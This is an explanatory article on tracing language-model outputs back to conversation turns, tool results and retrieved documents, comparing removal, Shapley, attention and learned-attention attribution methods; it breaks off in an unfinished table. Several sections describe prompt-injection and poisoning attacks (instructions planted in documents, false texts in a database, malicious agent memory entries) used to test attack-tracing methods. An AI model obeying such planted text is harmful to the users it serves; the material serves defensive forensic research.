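# Tracing a language model's output to earlier turns, retrieved documents and tool results

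## What does it mean to trace an answer back to part of a conversation?

In language model research, attribution means trying to find out where a piece of a model's output came from. A language model is a program that continues a text, which may contain instructions, questions, documents and the model's own earlier replies. A reader checking a figure, or a developer looking for the cause of a wrong action, wants to know which of these influenced the output. Researchers built most attribution methods for the simple case of one prompt followed by one answer. Chat assistants and agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling outside programs over many steps) leave a longer record, much of which the model wrote itself.

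In an invented conversation of six turns, each turn is one message. In turn 1 a customer of an online shop gives an order number, 48213, and asks whether the headphones can be returned. In turn 2 the assistant requests the refund policy for that order from a tool, a program outside the model. In turn 3 the tool returns the price paid, 80 dollars, and the policy: the shop accepts returns for 30 days, keeps 15 per cent if the box is open, and never refunds gift wrapping. In turn 4 the assistant summarises: the headphones can be returned within 30 days for the 80 dollars paid, less 15 per cent if the box is open. In turn 5 the customer says they opened the box and asks how much the refund would be. In turn 6 the assistant replies that the refund is 68 dollars after the 15 per cent deduction.

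We want to explain the output "68 dollars", which is called the target span. To do so, we have to identify the sources, the earlier pieces of the record that led the model to write that figure.

### One sequence of tokens

The full record of a conversation or agent run is its transcript. A person sees an exchange between several parties, but to the model "the chat is still just a sequence of tokens", according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running open models. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which software cuts text. A chat template is the rule that joins the messages into a single sequence and inserts control tokens to mark who is speaking. These markers vary even between closely related models. Of two chat models built on the same Mistral base model, one brackets each user message and the other labels each speaker,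 and either would do far worse with the other's markers. The template usually adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message.

Tool descriptions and results are part of the same sequence. The template inserts each tool's name, purpose and arguments, but not its code, as Hugging Face's *Expanding Chat Templates with Tools and Documents* explains. The model can't run tools itself, so it writes a request with the arguments filled in, and outside software executes the request and appends the result as a message with the role "tool".

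In the worked example in Hugging Face's *Tool use*, the parts of one short answer come from different places in the conversation. A user asks for the temperature in Paris, the model asks a tool for the temperature in "Paris, France", the tool returns the string "22", and the model answers that it is 22°C in Paris, France. The number came from the tool and the city from the user. The country first appeared in the model's request. Neither the question nor the result included the unit, but a system message, the operator's standing instruction at the top of the chat, had asked for the unit customary there.

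Templates handle retrieved documents less consistently. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of texts and gives the model the best matches. Some templates accept these passages as a separate list, but many ignore that list, so the developer has to put the passages in an ordinary message.

For attribution, it matters who supplied each turn. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, call system and user turns exogenous, because their content comes from outside, and assistant turns endogenous, because the model generated them. Tool results are a separate class, because an external program produces the wording but only in reply to a call that the model composed. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, divide the record into alternating observations and actions. Retrieved documents, stored memories and tool results count as observations,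 and reasoning steps and tool calls count as actions. Under either scheme, the refund policy in turn 3 came from the shop's database, which returned it because the model had put 48213 in its request.

### From the transcript to the next token

Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token:

p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So "68 dollars" has a probability given everything before it, and anyone who can run the model can edit the transcript and see how much that probability changes.

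The model has a separate vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as an encoding of the token itself. Every layer reads from it and adds a result to it, and that result stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it.

Most of this work happens within a single position. Attention is the exception: an attention head reads from the streams of other positions and writes into the stream of the current one. If vⱼ is the information the head extracts at position j, and Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i places on position j, the head collects

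rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

and writes a transformed version of rᵢ into the stream at position i. The weights A determine where information comes from, and separate matrices determine what information travels. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are two separable operations, and later methods often explain one and leave the other alone.

Position i can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Any information from turn 3 that the model uses when it writes "68" must therefore have come through attention, either directly from the tokens of turn 3 or through positions in between, such as those of the summary.

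### Three families of methods

Input attribution measures how sensitive the output was to each input token. Researchers score each token using gradients, attention weights or the effect of removing it. One early variant, contrastive explanation, identifies the tokens that led the model to favor one continuation over another, such as 68 over 80. In that case, it might plausibly single out "opened" and "15".

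Context attribution works with larger units and aims to identify which sentence, passage or turn led the model to make a given statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as splitting the context into sources s₁, …, s_d and giving each a number for its importance to the response. The sources are mostly sentences, though a source may be a whole document or a single word. To explain part of a response, the method uses the probability of that part given the context, the query and the response so far. In turn 6, for example, the response so far includes the words "after the 15 per cent deduction", so the model already has the 15 per cent in its current sentence when it reaches "68".

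These two families are not sharply separate. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies a procedure designed for sentences to single tokens with little change. The practical difference is that a reader can check a sentence for sense but often cannot do so with a heat map of word fragments.

Circuit tracing is used to study how the model got from the input to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes this computation in terms of features, which are directions in the model's activations that tend to represent one recognisable concept. For one prompt and one target token, the method produces an attribution graph, with features as nodes and estimated influences as weighted edges. In the refund case, one would hope to find features for a percentage deduction and an open box feeding into others that promote "68". Input and context attribution identify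 the relevant text but don't show the arithmetic. The graph accounts for the information that moved between positions, but not for why attention moved it.

### Influence and support

People also use "attribution" to mean finding a source that supports a statement. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call this corroborative attribution and distinguish it from contributive attribution, which looks for the sources that caused an output. Their discussion of contributive attribution focused mainly on training data and left the text of the prompt to an appendix. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then applied the distinction to context and chose the contributive sense, which is also the one that matters for tracing a conversation.

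Part of a conversation can influence an answer without supporting it, or support it without influencing it. As an example of the first, suppose that the summary in turn 4 had misread 15 per cent as 50 and the assistant had then promised 40 dollars. A search for support in turn 3 would find nothing, because the shop's policy doesn't justify that figure. A search for influence should still lead to the misread clause, where the repair has to start. The order number is a simpler example. It influenced the answer because it determined which policy the tool returned, but "48213" does not imply a refund of 68 dollars.

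In a more troubling example from Qian and colleagues, a customer asks for news of a delayed shipment and the agent issues a refund. It does this because its stored memory includes earlier refunds that earned high ratings, though those don't justify a refund here.

A document can support an answer without having influenced it, and this is harder to spot. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that gives Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that says the same. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have gotten the answer from its training data and then looked for a passage that agreed, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases. The paper therefore defines a faithful citation as one where the document was among those retrieved,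 supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) report in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of an unrelated Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still there. The citation evidently depended on the copied wording. The test doesn't establish where the model got the name, since it may well have known it without any passage.

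### Direct and total effect

Even for someone interested only in influence, "how much did turn 3 matter?" has two answers. Turn 3 could have shaped the final answer directly, when the model read it again at the end, or indirectly, by shaping the earlier summary. The model wrote that summary as output, but by turn 6 it is part of the input, just like the customer's words.

Causal statistics distinguishes total effects from direct effects. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes the total effect of one variable on another as what an experimenter observes after setting the first and letting everything else respond. The direct effect is what remains when the experimenter holds all intermediate variables constant. In one example, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them, which may act on the disease or alter how well the drug works. The total effect shows whether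 the drug helps people with their present habits, but doctors deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment need to know the drug's direct effect with and without aspirin.

In a transcript, let s be a source as recorded, s′ an altered version of it, m the recorded text between the source and the target, and y the target span. Then

direct effect = p(y | s, m) − p(y | s′, m)

total effect = p(y | s) − p(y | s′)

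In the second line, the text m between the source s and the output y can change with the source, so p(y | s) is Σₘ p(m | s) p(y | s, m), an average over all the ways the conversation might have continued.

If we change the 15 per cent in turn 3 to 25 and leave the rest alone, the summary in turn 4 still has 15 per cent. A model that relies on that summary will still answer 68 dollars, so the direct effect is close to zero. If the assistant then writes turn 4 again, the new summary has 25 per cent, the answer becomes 60 dollars, and the total effect is large. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents, where some steps have almost no direct effect but matter a great deal because they changed the choice made at a later step.

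The direct effect also depends on what the intermediate text contains. Pearl considers a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only alongside aspirin. The drug seems useless if aspirin is held at zero, its untreated level, but works if aspirin is held at a normal dose. Similarly, if someone rewrites turn 4 to mention the 30 days but no deduction, and holds it fixed, the model has to get the percentage from the clause in turn 3, and the direct effect of that clause becomes much larger. A small direct effect in the recorded run therefore doesn't prove that the model cannot use the source.

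The total effect can be smaller than the direct effect. If a tool returns a wrong figure and the assistant corrects it in its next reply, the correction counteracts the figure's direct effect on the final answer.

Changing turn 3 changes the model's internal vectors at the positions of turn 4, even if the text of turn 4 is held fixed, because attention carries information from turn 3 to turn 4. The direct effect as defined above includes influence that travels this way. Ameisen and colleagues use "direct" more narrowly, for a link between two features that passes through no third feature. All their links lie within a single pass of the network over a fixed text.

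Measuring a total effect requires generating new text and deciding how the world outside the model would respond to it. A different order number in turn 1 leads to a different tool call, which someone must run, and a different summary might have led the customer to ask a different question. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a thorough method called replay, which changes one step and has the agent make every later decision again.

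### What a good explanation would name

A good explanation of "68 dollars" includes the price and the 15 per cent clause in turn 3, where both numbers entered the conversation, and the summary in turn 4, which probably carried them forward. It includes the customer's remark in turn 5 that the box is open, because the deduction would not apply otherwise. It also includes the order number in turn 1, which led the tool to return this policy through the call in turn 2. It leaves out the gift-wrapping rule and the 30-day limit, which are next to the 15 per cent clause but did not affect the answer.

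Some people need only part of the chain. A developer who wants to know why the assistant misquoted a policy may be satisfied with turn 4. Turn 4 is little help to a customer disputing the refund, because the assistant's own summary isn't evidence of the shop's policy. Tang and colleagues use the term "provenance collapse" for cases where a method credits a nearby reply like this one and misses the original source behind it.

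That list of sources comes from reading the conversation, which shows only where the content could have come from. The model may have taken the 15 per cent from turn 3, turn 4 or both. It may also have drawn on a pattern learned in training, since shops often make such deductions, in which case part of the explanation lies outside the transcript. Tang and colleagues give the same caveat about the reference answers they use to score their method, noting that agreement with a careful annotation is not the same as agreement with the model's internal causal graph. Telling these possibilities apart requires changing the transcript or the model's activations and observing the effect on the answer.

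## What can be learned by removing parts of the conversation?

The most direct way to test whether a turn influenced an answer is to remove it and measure how likely the model is to give the same answer without it. Researchers call this ablation. In the refund conversation, one could remove the 15 per cent clause from turn 3 to test whether it led to "68 dollars".

The experimenter runs the model over the recorded transcript and notes the probability of the target span, "68 dollars". The experimenter then removes the clause being tested and runs the model again to get the probability of the same words. The model writes nothing new in either run. If the probability drops a lot, the clause mattered to the output.

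Leave-one-out repeats this for every source, removing one at a time from an otherwise complete transcript. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of source sᵢ as the drop in log-probability:

LOOᵢ = log p(y | C) − log p(y | C without sᵢ)

Here y is the target span and C is all the text before it. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. It also makes the score depend on ratios, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as much as a fall from 0.08 to 0.04.

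Leave-one-out measures a source's direct effect, because everything after the removed source stays as recorded. It needs one run of the model per source, plus one for the full transcript, so explaining a single phrase takes 301 runs when the conversation has 300 sentences and each is a source. Liu and colleagues use three shortcuts to reduce this computation. The first reuses earlier work. The model's internal vectors at any position depend only on earlier text, so when sentence 200 is removed, software can reuse the work already done on the first 199. This saves about half the computation over all the sources, though removing an early turn saves little because almost everything comes after it. The second shortcut is to remove whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that scored highest. The third is to use a smaller model from the same family to score the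 larger model's answer. Together, these shortcuts made leave-one-out at best 300 or more times faster on questions about supplied documents.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, go further and estimate all the leave-one-out scores from a number of runs that depends on the accuracy wanted and not on the number of sources. They model removal as gradually lowering a source's weight, and use derivatives in random directions to predict the effect of lowering it to zero. Their guarantee holds only if the model is "stable", which means roughly that the higher-order terms in this prediction shrink quickly. Their small experiment used twelve short passages, one question and a model of one billion parameters. They note that with so few sources it may be quicker to compute every score exactly. The method also has whatever faults leave-one-out scores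 have.

### When two turns contain the same fact

The main fault of leave-one-out is that it underrates information that appears in more than one turn. Suppose the 15 per cent figure appears in both the tool result and the summary. The model gives "68 dollars" a probability of 0.90 with both turns present, 0.88 with either one alone, and 0.10 with neither. Leave-one-out gives each turn a score of 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. A reader would conclude from these scores that neither turn mattered, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.80.

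The two sources can be different texts. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, imagine someone asking when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One retrieved text gives the date, and another contains a planted instruction to output that same date. Either text is enough to produce the answer, so removing one barely changes it, and an investigator relying on leave-one-out could overlook the planted instruction.

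The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by testing each source in the company of every possible subset of the others. With n sources in a set N, the Shapley value of source i is

φᵢ = Σ over R ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R) ]

where v(R) is the probability of the target span when only the sources in R are present. The first bracket is a weight. The formula amounts to adding the sources one by one in a random order, noting how much the probability rises when source i arrives, and averaging over all orders.

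Two turns can be added in only two orders. Adding the tool result first raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.88, a gain of 0.78. Adding it second, after the summary, raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.90, a gain of 0.02. The tool result's score is the average of these gains, 0.40, and the same calculation gives the summary 0.40. The two scores add up to 0.80, the total gain from both turns, as Shapley values always do.

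But unlike leave-one-out, the Shapley value does not show that removing a single fact can eliminate the whole effect. Suppose the model needs both the price of 80 dollars and the 15 per cent deduction, and each is useless without the other. Leave-one-out assigns the full effect to each fact, while the Shapley value assigns half to each.

| | Either turn is enough | Both facts are needed |
|---|---|---|
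| Probability with both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability with one | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Probability with neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The Shapley values are identical in the two columns. They can be used to identify which texts were involved, but anyone who wants to know whether correcting one turn would have changed the answer also needs the leave-one-out scores.

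The same weakness appears in other systems. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides credit among cooperating agents. If two agents do the same work, removing either leaves the other to supply the same reasoning, so leave-one-out gives neither any credit. Even in a case without duplicates, leave-one-out gave three agents scores of 0, 8 and 0, when their reference scores were 3, 11 and 0. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) documents a similar failure in choosing which retrieved passages to keep.

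A low leave-one-out score can also mean that the model learned the answer in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the scores to separate information supplied by the context from information learned in training. It discards negative scores, divides each remaining score by their total, and compares the resulting shares with 1/k, where k is the number of segments. A segment with a share of at least 1/k counts as support from the context. For the others, the rule attributes the information to training. This rule can fail when segments repeat the same information. Suppose the customer's remark about the open box scores 0.50, while the tool result and the summary score 0.02 each because they duplicate one another. The duplicates then have shares of about 4 per cent, far below the one-third threshold, so the rule would wrongly attribute the shop's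 policy to training.

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for most transcripts, because even twenty sources have more than a million subsets. In practice, researchers average over a random sample of orderings of the sources. Each ordering still takes about as many runs as there are sources.

### Learning from random removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced the task of context attribution with ContextCite, a method that needs less computation. It removes many randomly chosen sources at once, then works out which of them mattered.

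For each trial, the software in effect tosses a coin for every sentence in the context and removes those that come up tails. It runs the model on the remainder and records the probability p of the original target span. It converts p to log(p / (1 − p)), because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1 and a straight-line formula easily would. After some dozens of trials it fits a simple stand-in for the model, called a surrogate:

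log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Each vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of sentence i. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero.

The penalty lets the method work with fewer trials than ordinary regression, which needs at least as many trials as unknown weights. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and they used only 32 trials. Two sentences were responsible for most of the answer, and the surrogate accurately predicted the effect of removing them. To explain why so few trials can be enough, they cite a mathematical result: if only k of d sources matter, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to k log d. It therefore rises slowly with the length of the context but steadily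 with the number of sentences the answer depends on. The same trials can also explain any other statement in the response with little extra computation. A new response needs new trials, which motivated the later method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*.

ContextCite handles the two-turn example better than leave-one-out does. About a quarter of the trials remove both turns, so the fit picks up their joint effect. Without the penalty, and with enough trials, both turns get equal, large weights, so the method finds the right turns. But a sum of separate weights can't represent "either one is enough", so the surrogate overestimates how much deleting one turn would lower the probability. The best-fitting surrogate predicts probabilities of about 0.96 with both turns, 0.73 with one and 0.23 with neither, while the true values are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.10.

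Random removal is less likely to show that a piece of information mattered when more sources repeat it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that their linear formula would break down when many sources contain the same information, since the response would then change only if all of them were removed. Suppose five turns of a long conversation repeat an order number. A random trial removes all five with probability 1/32, so there is more than a one in three chance that none of 32 trials does. Those trials would then provide almost no evidence that the order number mattered.

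Tang and colleagues tested ContextCite on ConFETTI, a set of real multi-turn conversations with tool calls. The conversations had a median of 77 sentences, and each fit used 64 trials. When there are more weights than observations, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and only the penalty determines which set is chosen. They call the fit "underdetermined by construction". ContextCite gave non-zero weights to a small set of sentences and, with one of the four models tested, found about 41 per cent of the turns where the information had originally entered the conversation. Searching for text with a similar meaning found close to 60 per cent.

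It is less clear how much of that is due to the shortage of trials. The Antarctica example had even fewer trials per sentence and came out well. Averaged attention weights, which involve no fitting, found only 35 per cent of the original turns on the same conversations. So part of the problem must have another cause, probably that later replies stand in for their sources. But with so few trials, the method depends heavily on the assumption that few sentences matter. If the logarithm is natural and we ignore the unknown constant, k log d for 77 sentences is about 22 when five matter and about 65 when fifteen do. A refund that depends on an account number, a price, a policy, an exception and several restatements of each could easily depend on fifteen sentences rather than five.

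When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words as sources instead of sentences, the surrogate predicted the effects of removal less accurately. They suggest that an answer may depend on many individual words, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

### Searching a long context

TracLLM searches for the K pieces of text that contributed most to a model's output, instead of scoring every piece. The user chooses K, which is five by default. Wang and colleagues built the method mainly for investigating attacks in which someone has planted text among the documents a model reads.

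The method starts by dividing the context into a few large groups. With 200 texts and K = 5, where K is the number of groups kept each round, there would be eight groups of 25. The method treats each group as a single source and computes its Shapley value from sampled orders. It keeps the five groups with the highest values, discards the rest, and splits each remaining group in half, which gives ten groups of 12 or 13 texts. It repeats these steps until every remaining group is a single text, which takes about six rounds. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of texts, whereas the number needed for a direct Shapley estimate grows with the number of texts itself.

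Wang and colleagues made two changes to the scoring. The first, which they call denoising, averages only the largest fifth of a group's gains instead of all of them. A text that supplies half of an argument adds a lot when the other half is present and almost nothing when it is missing, so averaging the two hides the text's importance. In the example of the repeated 15 per cent, denoising would tend to give each turn its larger gain of 0.78 instead of 0.40. The scores no longer add up to a fixed total, so they measure each text's share less well, but the relevant texts stand out more.

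The second change is that TracLLM combines methods by running its search three times, once with Shapley values, once with leave-one-out, and once with a score for how probable the answer is when a group of texts is the only context. It then gives each text the highest of its three scores.

They tested the method against two kinds of attack on Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters. In the first, they inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in a long document and split the document into 100-word passages. The documents were stories (NarrativeQA), Wikipedia paragraphs (MuSiQue) and meeting transcripts (QMSum). In the second, they planted five false texts per question in a database of millions and gave the model the 50 texts that a search returned. Precision is the share of reported texts that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious texts that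 the method reported.

| Data | Average context | Leave-one-out precision | TracLLM precision | TracLLM recall | TracLLM seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 11,214 words | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
| NarrativeQA | 18,409 words | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 645 |
| QMSum | 10,614 words | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 359 |
| Natural Questions | 50 texts | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 144 |
| HotpotQA | 50 texts | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 135 |
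| MS MARCO | 50 texts | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 96 |

Leave-one-out performed poorly because the five planted instructions were redundant. Any one of them was enough to produce the attacker's answer, so removing one changed little. Recall in the long documents is lower than precision, probably because an instruction could be split across two passages. Both passages then counted as malicious, which could bring the total above five, but the method could report only five.

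Estimating Shapley values directly, with 20 sampled orders, was about as accurate as TracLLM but took several times as long, over an hour per answer on the stories.

A much simpler method did nearly as well in the main test. It gives the model one passage at a time and checks how probable the answer becomes. This matched TracLLM's precision and recall on MuSiQue and QMSum, and took about four seconds. The method works when each planted text is sufficient by itself. Wang and colleagues also planted pairs of texts that worked only together. One text gave Bob's favorite phrase, and the other told the model to output Bob's favorite phrase. On these pairs, testing passages singly found 14 per cent of the malicious texts, while TracLLM found 95 per cent. Conversations are usually more like these pairs. For example, the model needs the price and the policy as well as "I opened the box" to arrive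 at 68 dollars.

Wang and colleagues prove that, if K is large enough, the search with exact Shapley values finds every responsible text both when the answer appears only if all of them are present and when any one of them is enough. The refund answer needs the customer's remark in turn 5 together with the policy from either turn 3 or turn 4, so it fits neither case.

None of the six main tests searched a conversation between a user and an assistant. The closest test used an agent working with health records, whose memory of 50 past tasks contained three malicious entries. TracLLM found at least 98 per cent of these across five attacks. However, those entries were separate records, and none included the agent's summary of another.

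### Deleting, replacing and masking

All these methods depend on a run in which the source is "not there", and there are several ways to bring that about.

The simplest way to remove part of a conversation is to delete the text, as ContextCite does. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence removes the fact about where Charlie lives, but it also changes "he" from Charlie to John.

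This problem is worse in conversations with tools. If someone deletes turn 3 of the refund conversation, turn 2 still requests the policy, no result arrives, and turn 4 summarises the policy anyway. The probability of "68 dollars" might fall because the model no longer has the figures or because the transcript now looks broken, and the score is the same either way. Deleting the call along with its result keeps the format intact, but the score then measures the combined effect of both turns and can't show which of them mattered.

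Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention replacing a source with a placeholder as an alternative to deleting it. This preserves the order of the messages, so every tool call still has a result. But the model also reads the placeholder, and an empty result suggests that the lookup found nothing, which might make the model less willing to name any figure. Replacing the 15 per cent with 25 avoids the gap and tests only whether the answer depends on the number. However, the tool result then contradicts the summary, and the model may react to the contradiction.

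The third way leaves the text in place and stops the model from attending to it. Liaw and colleagues do this by adding a factor χⱼ to each term of the weighted sum that an attention head collects at position t:

oₜ = Σⱼ χⱼ exp(aₜⱼ) uⱼ / Σⱼ χⱼ exp(aₜⱼ)

The sums run over the positions up to t, uⱼ is the information at position j, and aₜⱼ is the raw score that determines how much attention it gets. A factor of 1 leaves a token unchanged and a factor of 0 hides it. They show that hiding a token in every head of every layer gives exactly the same result as deleting it and keeping the original position numbers of all the other tokens.

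Tang and colleagues chose masking when they ran ContextCite, because deletion requires reassembling the prompt and shifts the target span. Masking keeps the span at the same position in every trial, which makes the scores easier to compare with those of other methods. Because masking is equivalent to deletion, it also has most of deletion's other faults. If the mask hides a whole tool result, the call before it has no result, and "he" still ends up referring to John.

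A mask is equivalent to deleting a source only if it stops every later position from attending to that source. If it stops only the tokens of the final answer from attending to turn 3, information from the tool result can still reach the answer through the model's vectors at the positions of turn 4, even if the text of the summary doesn't contain it.

Even the full mask leaves the words of the summary, so the model can still take "15 per cent" from turn 4 whether someone deletes, blanks or hides turn 3. The same happens within a single reply. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The context supports the birth year, but removing the context may have little effect on the second sentence, because the first still provides the year.

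One remedy is to remove the source and its repetitions together, but the repetitions can be hard to find because a summary may paraphrase a figure or include it in a total. Removing parts at random or computing Shapley values catches some of these cases without first locating the copies, because both methods sometimes happen to remove all of them at once.

ContextCite and Shapley estimates, however, run the model on transcripts much further from a real conversation than leave-one-out does. Leave-one-out changes one turn and keeps the rest, whereas ContextCite typically removes half the sentences, and a Shapley estimate includes runs with almost nothing left. A chat model has probably seen very few conversations in training where an assistant summarises a document that no one supplied, or where half the sentences are missing. Its probabilities for such text may be a poor guide to how it behaves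 on complete transcripts. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the probabilities are also noisy because they shift with the length of the context, whatever the removed text contained.

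## Can attention, gradients or text similarity replace removal?

Removal methods run the model many times, often on transcripts that don't resemble real conversations. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that need less computation. A single run of the model produces attention weights, an additional backward pass gives gradients, and text similarity can be computed without running the model. None of these signals measures how the output changes when a source is removed, so they can replace removal only to the extent that they predict its effect.

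### Averaging attention

When the model writes "68", each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. Averaged attention treats this weight as a measure of influence. For a model with L layers and H heads per layer, the score of source s for target span y is

score(s) = (1 / |y|) Σ_{i ∈ y} Σ_{j ∈ s} (1 / LH) Σ_ℓ Σ_h Aᵢⱼ(ℓ, h)

where Aᵢⱼ(ℓ, h) is the weight that target token i places on source token j in head h of layer ℓ. The formula takes the mean over all layers and heads, adds up the weights on the source's tokens, and takes the mean over the target tokens. Tang and colleagues use this version for conversations. Because it adds up tokens, a long source has more chances to collect weight. Wang and colleagues, who developed AttnTrace, divide by the length of the source in their baseline. That causes the opposite problem, since a long passage with one decisive phrase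 gets a low average.

Much of the attention weight goes to tokens that have little to do with the answer. Wang and colleagues observe that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, such as full stops. Models also tend to put a lot of weight on the first tokens of a transcript, whatever their content. A head's weights must add up to 1, so some tokens receive weight even when none are relevant. Researchers call the tokens that collect this weight attention sinks. In the refund conversation, the opening words could get more weight than the 15 per cent clause for almost any target. The weight on full stops is harder to dismiss, because Wang and colleagues suspect that the model uses them to gather information about the preceding sentence.

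Scoring whole sentences reduces the distortion. A sentence usually has one full stop, so most sentences get a similar boost, whereas a full stop scored by itself can rank highest. Tang and colleagues compared scoring sentences with scoring words on ten ConFETTI conversations, using a version of averaged attention that also traces replies back to their sources. Scoring sentences found 13 percentage points more of the turns where information first entered the conversation.

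Even without sinks, an attention weight is weak evidence of cause. The weight scales the vector a head reads from a position, so a large weight on a very small vector adds little. Weights are never negative, so a passage that made the answer less likely can score as high as one that made it more likely. The positions of turn 4 also carry information from turn 3, so a weight on turn 4 could reflect either turn. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* cites a finding by Jain and Wallace that one can often change attention weights considerably with little effect on the output.

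### Learning which heads to use

Averaging attention across heads treats them all alike, although they do different things. In one example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, a model given a football report answers that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards, then lists all three distances as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attends strongly to those numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attend to seemingly unrelated words. The average over all heads is highest for an apparently arbitrary token.

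The paper's method, AT2, therefore learns a coefficient θ for each head:

score(s) = Σ_ℓ Σ_h θ(ℓ, h) a(ℓ, h, s)

Here a(ℓ, h, s) is one head's attention to the source, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the target. The coefficients come from removal experiments. For each of 2,000 training examples, the software hides a random set of tokens, half of them on average, and records the probability of a sentence in the response, repeating this 32 times. It then chooses the coefficients that maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the visible tokens and the log-odds of that probability.

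Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but explaining a new answer then takes no removals. ContextCite, at 64 runs per target, reaches the same number of runs after about 1,000 targets. The coefficients apply to only one model, so the training must be repeated for each new model.

In tests on news summaries and questions about documents, AT2 predicted the effects of removal about as well as surrogate models fitted separately to each answer using many removals. It consistently beat a gradient-based score and averaged attention, which did especially badly on one model, Phi-3.5-mini. AT2's coefficients worked about as well when trained on general instructions as when trained on the task itself. The results were similar when the sources included a reasoning model's own intermediate thoughts. Of these tests, that one is the closest to a conversation where the model rereads its earlier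 replies.

AT2 also helped choose what a model should read. On HotpotQA, where each question needs two passages out of several, keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the answers more than selecting passages by averaged attention or by a surrogate fitted with 32 removals.

An AT2 score predicts the effect of removing a piece of context, based on how the same attention heads behaved on other texts. It is therefore better evidence of cause than raw attention, but nobody has tested the prediction on the answer in question. Like ContextCite, AT2 adds up separate scores, so it cannot represent a case where either of two turns is enough to produce the answer.

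### When similar texts share attention

Repetition also causes a problem within the attention weights. A head computes a relevance score βⱼ for each token and converts the scores to weights:

αⱼ = exp(βⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(βᵢ)

If turns 3 and 4 both contain "15 per cent" and the relevant tokens have equal scores, neither can get more than half the weight. With five copies, the maximum is a fifth. Wang and colleagues prove a more general limit for m tokens that could each lead to the output:

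α_max ≤ 1 / (1 + (m − 1) exp(−‖q‖ √(2mλ/d)))

The vector q is the attention head's query, d is its dimension, and λ measures how much the m tokens differ in their keys, the vectors the head compares with q. If the keys are identical, λ is 0 and the limit is 1/m. If they are very different, the limit approaches 1, and repetition need not dilute the weight on any one token. In an experiment with planted texts that all supported the same false answer, the highest weight on any of their tokens fell as the number of texts rose, with context length held constant.

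AttnTrace deals with dilution by running the model on random subsets of the context. By default it makes 30 runs, each with 40 per cent of the texts. In a run that includes the tool result, the summary is missing about 60 per cent of the time, so the tool result often has no competitor. To reduce noise, AttnTrace averages only the five highest token weights within each text. The final score is

score(t) = (1 / B) Σ_b 1[t ∈ C_b] e_b(t)

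where B is the number of runs, C_b is the subset used in run b, e_b(t) is the average of text t's five highest weights in that run, and the indicator 1[…] is 0 if the text was absent. Because the formula divides by all 30 runs, chance affects the ranking. A text should appear in 12 runs on average, and one that appears in only 9 loses about a quarter of its expected score.

Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace and their earlier search method, TracLLM, on the same planted instructions and false texts. The table gives each method's precision.

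| Data | Gradient | Averaged attention | AT2 | AttnTrace | AttnTrace seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
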